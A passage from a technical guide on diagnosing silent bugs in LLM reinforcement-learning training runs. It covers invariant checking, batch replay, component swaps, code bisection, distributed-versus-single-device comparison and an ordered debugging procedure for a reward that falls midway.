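| Outputs change after a speed-up | KL divergence from BF16 rollouts, changes in routing |

### Rules that a healthy run obeys

Better records make diagnosis easier. In *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, Jiang and Huang (2026) argue that teams rely on coarse, noisy, periodically sampled signals that are little help in catching or diagnosing many errors. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. The loss curve looked healthy while the weights diverged across the GPUs, which made the checkpoints invalid. The developers took 10 days to notice the error and 4 more to diagnose and fix it.

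TrainCheck, a tool by Jiang and colleagues, looks for broken rules instead of unusual curves. It records function calls and variable states in training runs known to work, infers rules that always hold in those runs, and checks a new run against them. A rule might be that every GPU's copy of a certain weight is identical, or that the program clears old gradients before each update. A violation points to a particular variable or call, which narrows the search far more than a falling reward does.

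Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them, each within a single training iteration. It also found six previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries. TrainCheck needs a working run to learn its rules from, and a rule that held in that run by accident will cause false alarms elsewhere. Correct code that carries out a poor method breaks no rules, so a real violation is good evidence of a coding or infrastructure fault. The absence of violations is weaker evidence of an algorithmic cause, because the tool may not have learned the relevant rule.

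Many of these errors were not in the model's own code. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) describes a tool that runs 18 checks on a model with a single batch of data. The tool could not detect 15 of the 18 silent errors in TrainCheck's public materials, including lost data in transfers between GPUs, DeepSpeed and compiler bugs, badly seeded data loaders and a training loop that never cleared its gradients. It also could not detect six of nine silent PyTorch bugs from Stack Overflow. Both samples are small, and TrainCheck's developers chose theirs to test a tool for whole training pipelines, so these proportions may not apply to RLHF. But both samples suggest that an engineer who reads only the model code will probably miss the fault.

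Gwardys also measured how well checking that a model can memorise a single batch exposes bugs inside it. On 191 models not used to develop torchtest2, this test caught 22% of deliberately inserted bugs, while torchtest2 caught 78%. A model can memorise a batch even if it ignores its attention mask or mixes information between examples. One of torchtest2's 18 checks detects mixing by replacing one example in the batch and checking whether the outputs for the others change.

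### Replaying a saved batch

Replaying means putting saved rollouts through the training code again, as Huang and colleagues did with rollouts from OpenAI's program. The advantages, loss and gradient should match those of the original run, apart from rounding. The engineer needs the token IDs, masks, rewards and logged probabilities, and the weights and optimiser state from before the update.

If the gradient norm jumped at one step, the engineer replays that step twice on the same machine and compares the results with the log.

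| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The replays differ by more than rounding | A defective chip, or code whose result depends on timing |
| The replays match each other but not the log | A temporary hardware error, or a state that the checkpoint did not include |
| The replays match each other and the log | The batch, the method or a repeatable bug |

If the jump recurs, the engineer can split the batch in half, compute the gradient of each half and repeat with the half that has the larger norm. If one response out of 512 is responsible, the engineer will find it in nine splits. Reading that response may explain the jump, for example if it consists of 8,000 repeated tokens that earned a high reward.

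A replay tests the trainer but not the software that generated the responses. A replay in a fresh process may also miss bugs that depend on what the program did earlier. For example, a compiler may save an optimised version of the model and wrongly reuse it after the model's state has changed.

### Swapping one component

In a swap test, the engineer replaces one component with a slower one that the team trusts more and changes nothing else. If the component affects only the trainer, a saved batch is enough for the test. The engineer can turn off offloading, use a plain version of attention or run the calculation in FP32, then check whether the gradient changes by more than rounding would explain.

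PyTorch's compiler is a good candidate to test because it is easy to turn off. It converts model code into faster machine code, but bugs sometimes make it change the result. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of OLMo, an open language model, that failed to converge because of such a bug. Wrong outputs from compiled models made up 19.2% of PyTorch's high-priority bug reports over one year. Five existing testing tools together found only 33.8% of these bugs in a benchmark, so a compiler that has passed its tests can still be at fault.

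Some components take a longer run to test. To test the rollout engine, for example, the team has to generate new responses, perhaps with VeXact or another exact engine in place of the fast one, and train on them. Testing on a pruned proxy saves compute, if the proxy shows the same fault.

A swap can change more than the team intends. An exact engine generates more slowly, so more responses may exceed a time limit and receive zero reward. Switching from asynchronous to synchronous training removes staleness but also changes the timing and the load on the network. The team should confirm that response lengths, time-outs and the age of the weights are similar in both runs, or remove the time limit from both.

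### Bisecting code versions

If an older version of the software worked, the team can use bisection to search for the change that caused the failure. They test the version halfway between the last known good version and the first known bad one, then repeat the search in the half that must contain the change. With 64 candidate versions, this takes six tests.

All six tests have to be right, because a single mistake sends the search into the wrong half. If each test is a training run that is right 85% of the time, the chance that all six are right is only 38%, compared with 94% for tests that are right 99% of the time. It is therefore better to bisect using a number that barely varies, such as the gradient of a replayed batch or the gap between the trainer's probabilities and the rollout engine's.

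The versions compared in a bisection should include those of PyTorch, the rollout engine and the GPU drivers as well as the team's own code. If the team updated a library without recording it, a search through its own changes may identify one that didn't cause the failure. Bisection also can't help with a pipeline that never worked.

### Comparing a distributed run with a single device

You can check a distributed program against a simpler program that does the same calculation on one device, but rounding makes their results differ slightly even when both are correct. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to tell rounding differences from bugs, using a small version of the model that fits on one device.

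Their tool, TTrace, gives both programs the same starting weights and data and runs one training iteration. It records the inputs and outputs of each part of the network, the gradients, and the weights after the update. In the distributed run, each device may hold only part of a tensor (an array of numbers), so TTrace first joins the pieces. It then calculates the relative difference between the single-device tensor $A$ and the reassembled tensor $B$:

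$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\lVert A - B \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

The double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. TTrace measures how large a difference rounding can cause by running the single-device program a second time with random changes to its input, about the size of a rounding error. The difference between these two runs sets the threshold for each tensor. For example, if the changes alter a layer's output by 0.5%, a gap of 0.6% between the distributed and single-device programs is probably rounding, but a gap of 40% is not.

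One threshold for the whole network would not work, because rounding errors build up from layer to layer. Under the paper's assumptions, the expected error in a layer's output grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers before it. In the paper's measurements on a 128-layer BF16 model, rounding errors stayed close to BF16's precision, and the errors from two real bugs were about 100 times larger.

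An error in one layer changes the inputs to later layers, so many tensors may exceed their thresholds. To find the source, TTrace overwrites the inputs to every part of the network with the same values in both programs. Each part then starts from correct inputs, and only the faulty part produces a different output.

TTrace detected all 11 known silent bugs that its developers had collected from Megatron-LM and a related NVIDIA library. It also found three new ones, which NVIDIA confirmed. In one of the known bugs, splitting the model across devices made the program look up the wrong word embeddings. TTrace found this bug in 54 seconds, while the loss took about 4,000 iterations, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ from the correct run by 3%.

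For an RLHF run, a team could give both programs a saved batch with its advantages instead of ordinary training text. This would test the reinforcement learning loss as well as the network, but not the rollout engine or the reward model. The test can't detect errors that both programs share or that appear only after many steps.

### Testing the engine and the correction together

Suppose a run fails with a fast rollout engine, and a correction to the training algorithm rescues it. As the earlier discussion of remedies explained, this doesn't identify the cause. The team can learn more by testing both engines, each with and without the correction. In this invented example, the numbers are held-out accuracy at the end of training:

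| | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fast engine | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Exact engine | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The correction adds 0.45 with the fast engine (top row) and nothing with the exact one (bottom row), so it is probably compensating for an error in the fast engine. The same algorithm works without the correction when the engine is exact. With only the top row, the team might conclude that the algorithm had been unstable and that the correction fixed it.

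The difference between the two effects is called the interaction. If $F_0$ and $F_1$ are the fast engine's scores without and with the correction, and $E_0$ and $E_1$ are the exact engine's, then

$$I = (F_1 - F_0) - (E_1 - E_0) = 0.45 - (-0.01) = 0.46$$

Other patterns would point elsewhere. These numbers are also invented:

| Fast, without | Fast, with | Exact, without | Exact, with | Likely explanation |
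|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 | The fast engine |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.72 | The algorithm, or a bug in the trainer |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.70 | The engine and the algorithm, each contributing separately |
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.26 | Something else, such as the reward or the data |

In the second pattern, the run fails with either engine unless the team adds the correction. An algorithmic cause would produce this result, but so would a bug in the trainer, because all four runs use the same trainer. The team should check the trainer with a replayed batch before it blames the algorithm.

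Chance can also produce an apparent interaction. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the team runs $n$ seeds for each combination, the standard error of $I$ is $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With $\sigma = 0.05$ and three seeds it is 0.06, so an interaction of 0.46 is very unlikely to be chance. The team would need about eight seeds per combination, or 32 runs, to reliably detect an interaction of 0.10. When runs collapse, the spread is usually much larger, and an average of 0.25 may come from one good run and two failures, so the team should look at the individual scores as well as the averages.

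The GRPO experiments with VeXact cover three of these combinations, and their results match the first pattern. The fourth, an exact engine with a correction, was unnecessary because the corrections in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* depend on the ratio between the two engines' probabilities. With an exact engine, that ratio is always 1, so the corrections would change nothing. But a team that tries a lower learning rate or tighter clipping needs all four combinations, because those changes affect training with either engine.

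### A procedure for a reward that falls midway

The order of the tests matters because their costs differ so much. Suppose test A costs $c_A$ and finds the cause with probability $p_A$, while test B costs $c_B$ and finds it with probability $p_B$. If the tests look for different causes, running A first has the lower expected cost when

$$\frac{p_A}{c_A} > \frac{p_B}{c_B}$$

A script that takes 1 GPU-hour and has a 10% chance of finding the cause should come before a set of training runs that takes 1,000 GPU-hours and has a 50% chance.

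The procedure below applies this rule to a hypothetical run whose reward starts to fall at step 300, with checkpoints saved every 50 steps. The procedure's order is based on engineering judgement, since no study has compared different orders.

1. **Check what else changed near step 300.** The engineer looks for restarts, replaced machines, new data files, and jumps in the share of truncated or timed-out responses. If the fall disappears when the engineer leaves out timed-out responses, the time limit is the likely cause. This requires a log of events and a record of how each response ended.

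2. **Rescore old responses.** A separate script scores saved responses from steps 250 and 350. If its scores differ from the logged ones, the search ends at the reward code or the reward model's server. The run must have saved the full text, the raw reward and the version of the scorer.

3. **Test two checkpoints on the same prompts.** If the checkpoints from steps 250 and 350 do equally well, the policy hasn't got worse, and the training prompts probably became harder. The run must have recorded which prompts it used at each step. If the later checkpoint does worse, the search continues.

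4. **Compare the probabilities from the two engines.** The trainer calculates the probabilities of saved tokens using the weights that generated them. If the gap jumps immediately after a weight transfer and disappears when the engineer reloads the weights, the transfer failed. This requires the rollout engine's log-probabilities and the weight version for each response. A gap that grows slowly doesn't settle the matter, because a failing policy can widen it. An error in a token's logit changes its log-probability by about $1-p$ times as much, so the same rounding error matters far more for unlikely tokens.

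5. **Replay the updates before the fall.** Starting from the checkpoint at step 250, the trainer works through the saved batches without generating new text. If two replays disagree by more than rounding and the difference disappears on another machine, the first machine is at fault. The checkpoint must include the optimiser's state and the random seeds.

6. **Replay one batch with a slow, trusted trainer.** This version uses one device if the model fits, with no compiler or offloading. If its gradient differs by more than rounding, the trainer has a bug. The engineer can then restore the fast components one at a time or bisect the code versions, which requires a record of every software version.

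7. **Restart from step 250 with new seeds and no other changes.** If three restarts all stay healthy, the fall may have been bad luck or a temporary fault, and the team can continue from one of them while watching for another fall. If they fail again, the team has a reproducible failure for the next test. If they fail almost at once, the damage probably began earlier, and the team should try an older checkpoint.

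8. **Test both engines with and without a correction.** An interaction like the one in the invented example ends the search at the rollout engine. If the run also fails with the exact engine, the team can vary the learning rate, the number of gradient steps per batch and the KL penalty, one at a time.

With three seeds for each combination and 150 steps per run, the last test takes 1,800 training steps. The first six tests together take the equivalent of perhaps 100 steps, mostly for the replay from step 250. Over-optimisation is unlikely to explain this failure, because the reward model's own score is falling. It would be one of the most likely causes if the score that fell came from people or a separate judge.

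Saving the rollouts takes little space. A step with 512 responses of 4,000 tokens produces about 2 million tokens. Storing a token ID and two log-probabilities for each, at 4 bytes per number, takes about 25 MB per step, or 25 GB for 1,000 steps. Checkpoints are much larger. For a policy with 7 billion parameters, the FP32 weights and Adam's two running averages take about 84 GB, so 20 checkpoints take about 1.7 TB. A team that can't store that much can keep only the last few full checkpoints and save the weights alone at wider intervals. Once the reward starts to fall, the team should turn off automatic deletion of old checkpoints, or the last healthy one may be gone by the time anyone needs it.
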